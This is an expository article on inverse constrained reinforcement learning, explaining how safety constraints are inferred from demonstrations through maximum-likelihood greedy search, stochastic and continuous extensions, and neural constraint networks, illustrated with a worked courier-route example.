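# Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations

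## How avoided behaviour reveals a constraint

Inferring safety constraints from demonstrations means working out what is off limits in a task by watching a competent person or trained control program do it. Researchers usually write "expert", but "demonstrator" is the safer word because it leaves open how good the performance is.

Evidence of a constraint comes from the opportunities a demonstrator passes up. For example, a courier who earns more for faster delivery might still take the longer of two routes every day. The pay scheme can't explain that choice. The short route may cross a private yard, or a bridge that can't bear the van. An observer who has the map and knows the pay scheme can suspect that the short route is prohibited without knowing why, even if no one has come to harm there.

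*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same situation with a cartoon of two bridges and a lion. The lower bridge is the quicker way to the goal, but the demonstrator knows the lion is on it and takes the upper one. The simulator in which a new agent trains has no lion. An agent trained there on reward alone will take the lower bridge and meet the lion in the real world. An agent that also takes account of the demonstrator's detour has reason to avoid the lower bridge, even without knowing about the lion.

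This reasoning goes back at least to Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), who in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* classify as unsafe every trajectory that does better on the task objective than a safe, optimal demonstration. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) infers that an action is probably forbidden if the reward-optimal policy takes it and the demonstrator doesn't. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) use a learned model to generate variations on the demonstrated behaviour that earn more reward. These serve as synthetic examples of violations, so no real machine has to commit one.

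When a demonstrator passes up an option with a higher reward, a constraint is a likely explanation but not a certain one. The demonstrator may be acting out of habit or on a preference that the reward function omits. Much of the research is about when a prohibition is the better explanation.

### What goes in and what comes out

The learner (the program that infers the constraint) works from recorded demonstrations and a *nominal model*, which describes the environment and the reward without the hidden constraint. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a generic car model that might allow speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a particular car never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit, and never accelerates harder than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Both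 limits appear in the recordings as behaviour that never happens, and the method doesn't distinguish legal limits from mechanical ones. A nominal model can also come from a familiar situation. Scobee and Sastry learned a reward from recordings of people walking through an empty space, then used later recordings to locate an obstacle on the floor.

The nominal model is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states (where the courier is), a set of actions for each state (which way to turn), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run through the process. Its total reward is the sum of its step rewards, often discounted so that later rewards count less.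 A *policy* gives the probability of each available action in each state.

The learner has to use these to infer a *constraint set*, which is the set of forbidden states, actions or state-action pairs. Scobee and Sastry also allow constraints on features, which forbid every state-action pair with a certain property, such as being on grass.

The standard way to build prohibitions into a decision process is to use a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost for each state-action pair and a budget for the total. The policy must earn as much expected reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost within the budget. If costs are never negative, a budget of zero gives a *hard constraint*, meaning that the policy may never enter a state-action pair with a positive cost. A budget above zero gives a *soft constraint*. If crossing the yard costs 1 and the budget is 0.1, for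 example, the courier may cross on one trip in ten. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a soft constraint can allow single steps whose cost is far above the budget, provided they are rare enough. That would be a poor rule for a vehicle near pedestrians, and both Scobee and Sastry and Anwar and colleagues deal only with hard constraints.

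*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the older problem from which all this descends. It too starts from demonstrations, but it looks for the reward that the demonstrator is pursuing, and too many rewards fit. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, as Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note. *Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* holds the reward fixed and looks for the constraint instead. (Some researchers say "inverse constraint learning", among them the authors of *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025).)

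Researchers simplify the problem by assuming the reward is known. Liu and colleagues explain that different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, and that fixing the reward narrows the possibilities. This assumption is fairly reasonable in many tasks. Anwar and colleagues observe that most objectives have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and the first half is often easy to write. For the courier, it is "arrive soon". The second half contains the unwritten rules, which nobody has listed in full.

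### Three routes and a noisy demonstrator

Real demonstrators don't always take the best option, so the learner needs a model of how far they stray. The usual choice is the *maximum-entropy model* of Ziebart and colleagues. Where every action has a certain outcome, the model gives a trajectory ξ the probability

P(ξ) = exp(β · R(ξ)) / Z

Here R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(β · R) over all feasible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. β (beta), which Scobee and Sastry write explicitly, sets how closely the demonstrator follows reward. When β is zero, every feasible trajectory is equally probable, and as β grows, the best trajectory takes nearly all the probability. The name comes from the principle of choosing the distribution that reproduces the average features of the observed behaviour and adds no further preference.

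The courier now has three routes to the same door. Route A cuts through the yard, B follows the street and C takes the ring road. The routes share only their start and end points. Each minute of travel subtracts one point, so the totals are −4 for A, −6 for B and −8 for C. In this example β is 1, and we first assume that nothing is forbidden.

| Route | Total reward | exp(reward) | Probability without a constraint |
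|---|---|---|---|
| A (yard) | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.867 |
| B (street) | −6 | 0.0025 | 0.117 |
| C (ring road) | −8 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

In ten trips, this courier should take A about nine times and B about once. The courier took B on all ten recorded trips. Without a constraint, the probability of that is 0.117 to the tenth power, or about 5 in 10 billion.

Assuming that the courier is sloppier than β = 1 allows does little to help the unconstrained model explain the records. B lies between a better route and a worse one, so its probability is highest when the courier chooses at random, and even then it is only one third. The chance of taking B on all ten trips would still be only 1 in 59,049. The records are therefore very unlikely at any level of carelessness, and a rule against A begins to look like the better explanation.

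Nobody took C either, but the model predicts only 0.16 trips by C in every ten, so we would expect to see none whether or not the ring road is open. An unused route is evidence of a prohibition to the extent that the demonstrator had reason to use it.

The formula assigns probability to whole paths, and Ziebart and colleagues show why that matters with a three-path example. All three paths earn the same reward, and two of them share their first stretch. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a probability of one third. A model that applies the same kind of exponential preference at each turn gives the separate path one half and the other two a quarter each. Under the second model, a path can look avoided merely because it shares its first turn with another, which is a problem for a method that infers constraints from avoided behaviour.

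Ziebart and colleagues measured how far real drivers stray from the routes that a learned reward predicts. They used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and learned the reward from a fifth of the usable trips. On the remaining trips, the model's most probable route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 79 per cent of the distance, compared with 72 per cent for a rule that always predicts the fastest route. Only 53 per cent of the trips kept to the predicted route for at least nine tenths of the distance. Nearly half the trips therefore departed noticeably from the prediction, even though the reward was fitted to the same drivers, so a single detour is weak evidence of a prohibition. The courier's case is stronger because the courier made the same detour ten times in a row.

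### Why state the constraint at all

A more direct way to use the ten demonstrations is to copy them. In *behaviour cloning*, a program learns to map each state to the action that the demonstrator took there. This could work well for the courier's own trip, but Liu and colleagues list two weaknesses. Small prediction errors take the copy into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger errors, and a copied policy transfers badly to an environment with different dynamics. The copy also contains no rule about the yard. If the depot moved to the other side of town, the copy would be useless, but "keep out of the yard" would still apply.

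Chou and colleagues argue for explicit constraints. An autonomous car must avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going, so a constraint learned on one trip should apply on others. They add that a constraint is sometimes easier to interpret than a cost function. A person who reads "the yard is forbidden" can object that the yard is open to vans on weekdays, but would find it much harder to spot the same mistake in the weights of a neural network that avoids the yard.

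Anwar and colleagues tested the claim about reuse in simulation. They learned a constraint from a four-legged robot that had to stay out of one region of the plane, then imposed it on two other agents: the same robot with two of its legs disabled, and a simple point-like robot rewarded for moving in a circle. With this constraint, both agents performed as well as a demonstrator. A variant of a well-known imitation method had done equally well on the original task. After the transfer, its agents broke no rules but earned less reward than an agent that had no information about the constraint, apparently because the variant had marked far too much as forbidden. Good behaviour on the original task is therefore a poor test of whether the learned constraint is right. Because the experiment used one simple boundary in a simulator, it is better evidence that transfer is possible than of how often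 to expect it.

The third reason is enforcement. A *safety filter* sits between a task controller and the machine it commands. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) divide the filter into a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that overrides only the actions the monitor flags.

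Someone has to specify what the filter should prevent, and an inferred constraint can serve as that specification. The 2025 work on neural control barrier functions combines constraint inference with filtering, using a barrier function as the monitor's test. Wang and colleagues use "constraint set" for the states in which the system must *remain*, which can confuse readers. They call its complement, the forbidden states, the failure set.

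### What the inference takes for granted

The argument from the unused route to the forbidden yard has premises, and everything built on it inherits them.

The reward must be correct. Suppose that A carries a toll worth 3 points and the nominal model leaves it out. The courier's true rewards are then −7, −6 and −8, so B is the best route and has a probability of 0.665. The probability of taking B on all ten trips is now about 1.7 per cent, which is low but tens of millions of times higher than before, even though nothing is forbidden. A learner without the toll in its model would still be inclined to mark the yard as forbidden, which would be a *spurious constraint*, a ban on something that is allowed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) names two restrictive assumptions in existing work, that the reward is fully known and that all demonstrations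 come from a single type of demonstrator. Its method sorts the demonstrations into groups and learns separate reward weights for each group, along with constraints that all the groups share.

The model of the dynamics must be correct too. If a loaded van needs seven minutes to cross the steep yard but the nominal model allows four, the arithmetic is the same as with the toll. Chance makes the problem worse. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their formula is exact only when the outcomes of actions are certain, and Anwar and colleagues' method has the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues fit the dynamics to the recorded trips instead of requiring them in advance. However, this fit is likely to be best near the routes the demonstrator took, while the inference depends on the routes the demonstrator avoided.

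Lastly, the demonstrator must be nearly optimal and must obey the constraint. Chou and colleagues define "nearly" as at most a fraction δ worse than the best permitted demonstration. With δ at 0.5, a courier whose best route takes four minutes may take six, and then B is acceptable behaviour even if nothing is forbidden. In Scobee and Sastry's method, obedience is the stricter requirement, because the learner can infer a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If the courier is late once and cuts through the yard, that trip rules out any constraint that includes the yard, however many other trips went round it. The learner then reports the yard as open even though it is forbidden, which is a *missed constraint*.

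## Inferring constraints by maximum likelihood in a small discrete model

A rule against route A explains the courier's ten trips, but so does a rule against both A and C, so the learner needs a way to compare them. For each candidate constraint set, Scobee and Sastry calculate the likelihood, which is how probable the demonstrations would be if that set were in force, and pick the set with the highest likelihood. They treat all candidates as equally plausible beforehand, so by Bayes' rule the chosen set is also the most probable one given the demonstrations. The method needs a nominal model small enough to list every state and action.

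### How a constraint changes the likelihood

A constraint makes some trajectories infeasible. In the maximum-entropy model their probability falls to zero, and they drop out of the normalising sum Z. If the N demonstrations in a data set D are independent of one another, their joint probability under a constraint set C is

P(D | C) = (1 / Z(C)^N) · ∏ exp(β · R(ξ)) · 1_C(ξ)

The product runs over the demonstrations. The indicator 1_C(ξ) equals 1 if trajectory ξ respects C and 0 if it doesn't. Z(C) is the sum of exp(β · R) over every trajectory that respects C.

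The demonstrations' rewards do not depend on C, so C affects the likelihood only through the indicators and Z(C). If any demonstration breaks C, its indicator is zero, which makes the whole product zero and eliminates C. Otherwise, a smaller Z(C) means a higher likelihood. The best constraint set therefore removes as much as possible from the sum in Z(C) without removing any demonstration.

Let Φ(C) be the probability that a trajectory would violate C when no constraint is in force. In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) write the sum with the constraint as Z(C) = Z₀ · (1 − Φ(C)), where Z₀ is the sum without it. Adding the constraint therefore multiplies the probability of every demonstration by 1 / (1 − Φ(C)), which raises each demonstration's log-likelihood by −log(1 − Φ(C)).

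For the courier, a ban on A removes 0.867 of the probability. Z falls from 0.0211 to 0.0028, and the probability of B rises from 0.117 to 0.881. This raises the log-likelihood by 2.02 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per trip, or about 20 nats over ten trips, which makes the records about 570 million times more probable. A ban on C alone would remove only 0.016 of the probability and add 0.016 nats per trip. B cannot be banned, because the courier took it.

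Banning a state can also require banning actions elsewhere. If a lane leads only into the forbidden yard, a van that enters the lane has no permitted move left, so its trip must end in a violation. Scobee and Sastry therefore forbid actions that lead with certainty into such dead ends, and repeat the step until no new dead ends appear.

### Finding the share of trajectories a ban would remove

Even a modest grid has far too many trajectories to list, so Scobee and Sastry compute Φ for all the candidates together by adapting an algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues. That algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the demonstrator's expected policy, then forwards from the start to find how often the demonstrator is expected to visit each state.

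The original forward pass computes the expected number of visits to each cell, but the quantity needed here is the fraction of trajectories that pass through it. If a tenth of trajectories pass through one cell three times each, and a fifth pass through another cell once, the first cell has more expected visits (0.3 against 0.2), but banning the second would remove twice as many trajectories.

The modified pass counts each trajectory once. For every state and time step it stores the probability of being in that state. Alongside, it stores the part of that probability belonging to trajectories that have already touched a given item, where an item is any single state, action or feature. When an action touches the item, the algorithm adds only the trajectories that hadn't touched it before:

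new contacts = (probability of being here) − (probability of being here after an earlier contact)

It then passes both quantities to the next states, in proportion to the policy and the transition probabilities. Summing over all states at the final step gives the share of trajectories that ever touch the item, which is Φ for a ban on that item.

### Adding one constraint at a time

The learner also needs a list of candidate constraints, because an unrestricted search would forbid everything that no demonstration touched. Scobee and Sastry considered searching all combinations of small constraints with a penalty on size, but the number of combinations doubles with every candidate. Their test grid has 81 cells, eight moves and two coloured features, and those 91 items alone allow more than 10²⁷ combinations.

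They settled on a greedy search over single items:

1. Start with an empty constraint set.
2. Compute Φ for each remaining candidate in the model as it now stands, and discard any candidate that a demonstration touches.
3. Take the candidate with the largest Φ and measure how much closer it would bring the model to the demonstrations.
4. If the improvement is no more than a chosen threshold, stop without adding it. Otherwise add it and return to step 2.

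Finding the best combination of i candidates is a version of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a limited number of sets to cover as much as possible. A known result for that problem carries over. After i rounds, the greedy search has removed at least

1 − ((i − 1) / i)^i

of the probability that the best combination of i candidates would have removed. The guaranteed share is 1 for i = 1, 0.75 for i = 2 and about 0.70 for i = 3. It keeps falling slowly towards 0.63.

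The guarantee covers only how much probability the search removes, so the search can still pick wrong constraints. Suppose drivers in a town avoid four routes that the model expects with probabilities 0.20, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.20. The first two cross a north bridge, the last two cross a south bridge, and the middle two share a square. If the council has closed both bridges, the true constraints are bans on the bridges, which together remove 0.82. The greedy search starts with the square, because banning it removes 0.42 and banning either bridge removes only 0.41. Banning one bridge then adds 0.20, for a total of 0.62, just above the guaranteed three quarters of 0.82. In the third round the search bans the other bridge. It has now found both true constraints, but it also keeps the ban on the open square because the algorithm can't remove a constraint once added.

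Differences in size between candidate constraints can also bias the choice. Stocking and colleagues advise using candidate regions of equal size, since a larger region can account for more of a demonstrator's odd behaviour just by covering more ground. Scobee and Sastry see it as an advantage that their method ranks states, actions and features on one scale, but this means that a ban on "grass", which can cover many cells, competes with a ban on a single cell.

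### When to stop

Scobee and Sastry measure the improvement in step 3 by *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence), which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. For the observed distribution of trajectories P_D and the model's distribution P_C, it is

KL(P_D ‖ P_C) = Σ P_D(ξ) · log(P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ))

They avoid using the raw probability of the data as a stopping test because it shrinks with every extra demonstration, however well the model fits. The KL divergence depends only on the proportions of the trajectories. Adding constraints doesn't change P_D, so the drop in divergence equals the gain in log-likelihood per demonstration, −log(1 − Φ).

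With a threshold of 0.1, the learner forbids any untouched item that would appear in more than about 9.5 per cent of trajectories under its current model. With a threshold of 0.2, the cutoff is 18 per cent.

The courier's case shows how much can hang on the choice.

| Round | Candidate | Share of trips removed | Gain per trip (nats) | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (yard) | 0.867 | 2.016 | 0.881 |
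| 1 | C (ring road) | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.119 |
| 2, with A forbidden | C (ring road) | 0.119 | 0.127 | 1.000 |

In the first round, the learner forbids A, the yard, under either threshold. With A forbidden, the model expects C, the ring road, on nearly 12 per cent of trips, and the gain from forbidding C rises to 0.127. The learner therefore forbids C if the threshold is 0.1 but not if it is 0.2. Yet the records contain very little evidence that C is forbidden, because a courier who could use C but not A would still take B ten times in a row with a probability of 0.28.

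The value of β matters just as much. If β is 2, the expected share of trips on C in the second round is only 1.8 per cent, and the learner leaves the ring road open even at the lower threshold. If β is 0.5, the expected share is 27 per cent, the gain is 0.31, and the learner forbids the ring road at both thresholds. If the demonstrator is assumed to be careless, poor routes should appear more often, so their absence is stronger evidence of a constraint.

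The stopping rule works per demonstration, so one trip along B would give the same gain of 2.02 as ten trips, and the learner would still forbid the yard. More trips do help by giving the courier more chances to use an open route and so eliminate a false ban. If the ring road is open, the chance that the courier has never used it falls from 28 per cent after ten trips to about 2 per cent after thirty.

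Stocking and colleagues offer a measure of confidence that does grow with the amount of data. They consider the simple case in which there is either one constraint, the top-ranked candidate, or none. If p is the prior probability that the constraint is real and N demonstrations have respected it, Bayes' rule gives

P(real | N demonstrations) = p / (p + (1 − Φ)^N · (1 − p))

With a prior of 10 per cent, the probability that the yard is off limits is 45 per cent after one trip, 86 per cent after two, and close to 100 per cent after ten. If we then assume the yard is off limits, the same ten trips raise the probability of a ban on the ring road from 10 to only 28 per cent. These probabilities seem to summarise the evidence much better than a yes or no from the threshold. Calculating them takes a lot of computation when several constraints may hold together, and Stocking and colleagues left that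 case to later work. Liu and colleagues describe a later Bayesian method for discrete states that samples whole constraint sets and estimates their probabilities from the samples.

### The grid and the volunteers

Scobee and Sastry first tested the method in a simulated 9-by-9 grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, has to reach the bottom-right one, and can move in eight directions. Its reward is the negative of the distance it travels. Some cells produce a "green" or a "blue" feature. The true model contained constraints on states, actions and features, and they drew 100 demonstrations from it. The learner started from a nominal model without these constraints and used a threshold of 0.1. It selected a feature constraint, an action constraint and state constraints, all of which were in the true model.

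The method missed one real constraint, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent travelling from left to right has almost no reason to make that move, so its absence from the recordings is unsurprising, and banning it removes almost no probability. The omission does no harm in this task, but an agent using the same constraint set to travel from the bottom-right corner to the top-left would have a strong reason to make the forbidden move.

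The researchers then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging ten independent draws for each setting. The proportion of selected constraints that weren't real fell with more demonstrations and rose with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model could match the demonstrations very closely while containing many spurious constraints, so a good fit doesn't prove that the constraints are right. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 as a good compromise, but they could identify it only because they knew the true constraints, which someone working with real-world demonstrations wouldn't know.

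For their second test, they used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. They divided the floor into cells one foot square and limited the possible constraints to bans on cells. The reward came from the recordings of people crossing the empty space. The learner found the obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three cells outside the obstacle and missed some cells inside it.

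The unmarked cells have the same explanation as the diagonal move. Once the learner had forbidden part of the obstacle, its model assigned too little probability to people reaching the remaining cells for those cells to pass the threshold. Lowering the threshold would have added them, but probably also more spurious constraints. The inferred constraints are adequate for predicting where people will walk, but they omit parts of the obstacle, and a robot approaching from another side could run into one.

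*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the greedy loop, as part of a procedure that sorts demonstrators into groups with different preferences. It bans a cell according to the average gain over all the trajectories. The paper describes setting the threshold as arguably the most critical step, and cites a usual range of 0.01 to 2, which corresponds to 1 to 86 per cent of expected trips. In a 6-by-6 grid with 20 demonstrations, the method marked the truly impassable water tiles, but also several ordinary tiles that no demonstrator happened to visit.

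On a 5-by-5 grid, the study reports a mean squared error of 0.027 for the new method and 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood baseline. If each cell is either forbidden or open, that is less than one wrong cell in 25 compared with about six. Sorting into groups doesn't seem to explain the improvement. In a separate comparison over 50 random data sets, the error was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two, a small difference compared with the variation between data sets. Learning the reward may explain more of it, because both versions learn reward weights from the recordings, while the baseline takes the reward as given. Even the two-group version had a precision of 0.87, so roughly one in eight of the cells it marked as forbidden was open.

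### When actions have uncertain outcomes

Everything so far assumes that each action has one certain result. When results are partly random, a model that weights whole trajectories by reward can treat luck as a choice. For example, a courier's trip may be quick because every light happened to be green, which the courier didn't choose.

It is unclear whether a driver has broken the constraint if the van skids into the yard on ice. In an appendix, Scobee and Sastry suggest handling such cases by assuming that whoever selected the demonstrations left out any run that chance carried into a forbidden state. The learner can then delete transitions into forbidden states from its model and scale up the probabilities of the remaining ones. Scobee and Sastry are clear that this describes the selected recordings and not the real dynamics, in which the van can still skid.

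McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuild the model instead. They use *causal entropy*, which conditions each choice only on what has already happened. Leaving out the time index, with r(s, a) for the reward of one step and E for the average over possible next states s′, the demonstrator's policy under a constraint C is

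Q_C(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V_C(s′)]

V_C(s) = log Σ exp(Q_C(s, a)), summed over the permitted actions

P_C(a | s) = exp(Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)) for a permitted action, and 0 otherwise

Q_C is the value of taking an action and then carrying on in the same noisy way, and V_C is the value of being in a state. The quantity exp(V_C), taken at the starting state s₀, now does the work of Z(C). To compare constraints, the learner computes the ratio

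F(C) = exp(V_C(s₀)) / exp(V₀(s₀))

where V₀ is the value before the new constraint. Among the candidates that the demonstrations allow, the smallest F wins. When outcomes are certain, F is the same as 1 − Φ, so a ban on the courier's yard has an F of 0.133. McPherson and colleagues show that one backward pass can compute V₀ and the ratios for all candidates together. The cost grows with the number of states and actions in the same way as in the version without chance.

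They also replace the outright ban with a *chance constraint*. For each dangerous state x, the demonstrator may take an action only if the probability of landing in x is at most ψ(x). Setting ψ to 0 bans any risk, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint. Suppose route B has an icy bend where a van slides into the yard one time in twenty. With ψ at 0, the courier's own trips would contradict a ban on the yard. With ψ at 0.05, the bend is acceptable, but driving straight through the yard still isn't.

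The learner sets ψ to the lowest value the demonstrations allow, which is the largest risk of entering x that any demonstrated action carried. It raises this value if necessary so that every state next to x has at least one permitted action. It calculates the risk from the model's transition probabilities, regardless of whether a recorded van actually slid, so a run that ended badly through bad luck needn't eliminate the constraint.

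McPherson and colleagues ran a small test, simulating 100 demonstrations on a grid where each move had a 10 per cent chance of going in one of the other seven directions. The first few constraints the learner selected raised the likelihood sharply, and the gains dropped off after the fourth. In the text, they report that the learner had recovered the true constraints by the fifth round. In the figure caption they claim less, writing that the fifth constraint selected was real, but that the sixth was a mistake at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered and that the learner had not found the real constraints beyond that edge. The experiment supports the calculation when moves have random outcomes, but it hardly tests whether the learner can discover how much risk a demonstrator accepts, because they fixed ψ at 0.25 for every state in both the true model and the candidates.

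### From cells to continuous motion

The simplest way to apply a discrete model to a system with continuous states, such as a pendulum or a car, is to divide those states into cells, as Stocking and colleagues did in 2021. They simulated each action for a short fixed time from the centre of each cell and recorded the cell where the system ended up. They also recorded every candidate region it crossed on the way, so that the model couldn't jump over a forbidden region between two steps.

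The method was tested on a simulated pendulum, described by its angle and angular velocity, with 100 candidate regions. After nine demonstrations, the true constraint was typically among the five most likely candidates, even when the grid was coarse. The method's weakness is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten divisions per dimension, the pendulum has 100 cells, a four-dimensional system has 10,000, and a six-dimensional system has a million.

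Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, use sampling instead of dividing the state space into cells. The ratio Z(C) / Z₀ is the probability that an unconstrained trajectory respects C. The learner can estimate this probability by generating many trajectories from the unconstrained model and finding the fraction that avoid C, without computing Z(C) or Z₀.

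To generate the trajectories, the researchers train a policy π by deep reinforcement learning to maximise

E[R(ξ) − (1/β) · log π(ξ)]

The first term favours reward and the second favours variety, and balancing them makes the policy approximate the maximum-entropy model. The policy chooses from a fixed list of actions at each step, because the usual continuous policies tend to produce only one overall strategy. For example, a driver might pass an obstacle on either side, and the samples need to include both.

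With 10,000 samples, the chance that an estimated share is off by more than 0.02 is below one in a thousand. That figure covers only sampling error, and more samples won't help if the trained policy is a poor match for the demonstrator.

Very good demonstrators cause a different problem. If β were 5, an unconstrained courier would take something other than A about once in 22,000 trips, so 10,000 samples would probably contain no example of what a constrained courier does. Stocking and colleagues avoid this by sampling at a lower value, β_s, and correcting to the demonstrator's value, β_d. They keep the samples that respect C and average exp((β_d − β_s) · R(ξ)) over them. This gives the ratio between the two normalising sums under C, which the learner can use to compute the ranking it would have obtained at β_d.

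The learner ranks the candidate constraints before using the demonstrations. It then eliminates any that a demonstration violates and reports the highest-ranked one left. If the task and the candidates are known beforehand, this last step is almost instantaneous.

On the simulated pendulum, the sampling method did about as well as the grid method when the constraint lay near a stable resting position. It did better where the motion was unstable and the grid's errors mattered more. The researchers then ran an experiment with a real one-tenth-scale car, which a person steered by remote control along a short track with an obstacle marked in the right lane. The learner chose among 28 regions, 14 in each lane, and inferred the constraint separately from each of seven drives. It picked the region that best matched the obstacle in three drives and a neighbouring region in the other four. In those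 four, the person had turned a little earlier than necessary, and the learner treated this margin of caution as part of the obstacle.

Combining the seven drives should correct the error. The ranking was the same for all of them, so the neighbouring region must have ranked above the correct one. The learner can only have passed it over three times because those three drives touched it, and any one of them is enough to rule it out.

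The car's obstacle was also easy to find because the researchers' list of candidate constraints included a region that nearly matched it. Someone has to write such a list for every new system, and the learner can't infer a constraint that isn't on it. Anwar and colleagues start from the same likelihood but represent the constraint with a neural network, so they don't need a list.

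## Learning a constraint function with a neural network

A walking robot's state can contain more than a hundred numbers, which is far too many to divide the state space into cells and forbid them one at a time. Anwar and colleagues instead used gradient ascent on the likelihood to train a function that scores every state-action pair. They called the task inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), a name that now covers a family of methods. Their method doesn't require the transition probabilities, but it does require a simulator in which the learner can run a policy many thousands of times.

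### A classifier in place of the indicator

The indicator in the likelihood jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient methods can't improve it a little at a time. Anwar and colleagues replace it with a neural network ζ (zeta), which takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 and 1. A score near 1 means "allowed" and a score near 0 means "forbidden". The score of a whole trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps:

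ζ(ξ) = ζ(s₁, a₁) · ζ(s₂, a₂) · … · ζ(s_T, a_T)

One forbidden step brings the product of the step scores close to zero, as a hard constraint requires. But the product also shrinks as trajectories get longer, so a thousand steps that each score 0.999 give a product of only 0.37.

With ζ in place of the indicator, the log-likelihood per demonstration is

L = average over the demonstrations of [β · R(ξ) + log ζ(ξ)] − log Z

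where Z is now the sum of exp(β · R(ξ)) · ζ(ξ) over all trajectories. The rewards don't depend on the network's parameters, so they vanish from the gradient. The derivative of log Z is itself an average, because a maximum-entropy policy under the current constraint takes each trajectory with probability exp(β · R(ξ)) · ζ(ξ) / Z. This gives

∇L = (average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the current policy's trajectories)

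Each update therefore raises ζ where the demonstrator goes more often than the policy and lowers it where the demonstrator goes less often. If the two behave alike, the averages cancel and the constraint stops changing. The learner can estimate the second average by running the policy in the simulator, so it doesn't need to calculate Z.

### One update on the three routes

Suppose each of the courier's three routes has a single score that starts at 0.5. Equal scores cancel out of the policy's probabilities, so the first policy takes route A on 87 per cent of trips, just as it would with no constraint. For each route, the gradient with respect to log ζ is the courier's share of trips on that route minus the policy's share.

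| Route | Courier's share | Policy's share at first | Gradient at first | Policy's share once A is excluded | Gradient once A is excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (yard) | 0 | 0.867 | −0.867 | 0 | 0 |
| B (street) | 1 | 0.117 | +0.883 | 0.881 | +0.119 |
| C (ring road) | 0 | 0.016 | −0.016 | 0.119 | −0.119 |

A single update isn't enough to rule out the yard. The network computes each score by passing a number through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the learner adjusts that number with a step size of 1, the scores become 0.39 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.50 for C. A policy retrained on these scores still takes A on 81 per cent of trips. A's score approaches zero only after many rounds.

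By then the ring road, C, is at risk of being excluded too. With A excluded, the policy uses C more often, and the downward pull on C is over seven times as strong as it was at first. The courier never drove C, so no demonstration counteracts that pull. The greedy search had the same problem, and its stopping threshold determined whether it excluded C.

Here, the only term that pushes C's score back up is a *regulariser*, an extra penalty that discourages the network from marking things as forbidden:

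penalty = δ · Σ |1 − ζ(ξ)|

The sum covers both the demonstrations and the policy's trajectories. The weight δ is below 1, and Anwar and colleagues used 0.5 or 0.6. They intend the penalty to favour the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

In the three-route example, this protection seems weak. If the penalty is an average over the policy's trips, as the likelihood gradient is, it raises an unused route's score at a rate of δ times the route's share of those trips. The likelihood lowers the score at a rate of that share divided by the score. Since δ and the score are both below 1, the second rate is always larger, and the penalty only slows the decline. The published formula uses a sum, which makes the penalty stronger but protects A as much as C. The two routes differ in how fast their scores fall, since the initial pull on A is more than fifty times the pull on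 C. The number of training rounds therefore partly plays the role that the threshold played in the greedy search.

A real network doesn't keep an independent score for each route, which may help. If its inputs include the type of road, for example, raising the score of B, a public street, could also raise the score of the ring road.

### The training loop

The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates the loop with an agent crossing a grid. In the first round, the agent takes the straight path to the goal. The demonstrator went another way, so the learner marks part of the straight path as forbidden. In the second round, the agent finds a path around the marked area, and the learner marks part of that path too. The rounds continue until the agent's path matches the demonstrator's.

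In Anwar and colleagues' version, each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy to earn reward under the current constraint.
2. Run the policy and record its trajectories.
3. Update the constraint network several times, using the demonstrations and the recorded trajectories.
4. Stop updating when the constraint has changed so much that the recorded trajectories are out of date, and return to step 1.

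**Training the policy.** The first step solves

minimise over λ ≥ 0, maximise over π: E[R(ξ)] + (1/β) · H(π) − λ · (E[1 − ζ(ξ)] − α)

The cost of a trajectory is 1 − ζ(ξ), and α is the upper limit on its expected value. H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its behaviour is. The *Lagrange multiplier* λ sets how heavily cost is penalised. Training raises λ while the policy's expected cost is above α and lowers it while the expected cost is below α. Anwar and colleagues improve the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes a policy in small steps.

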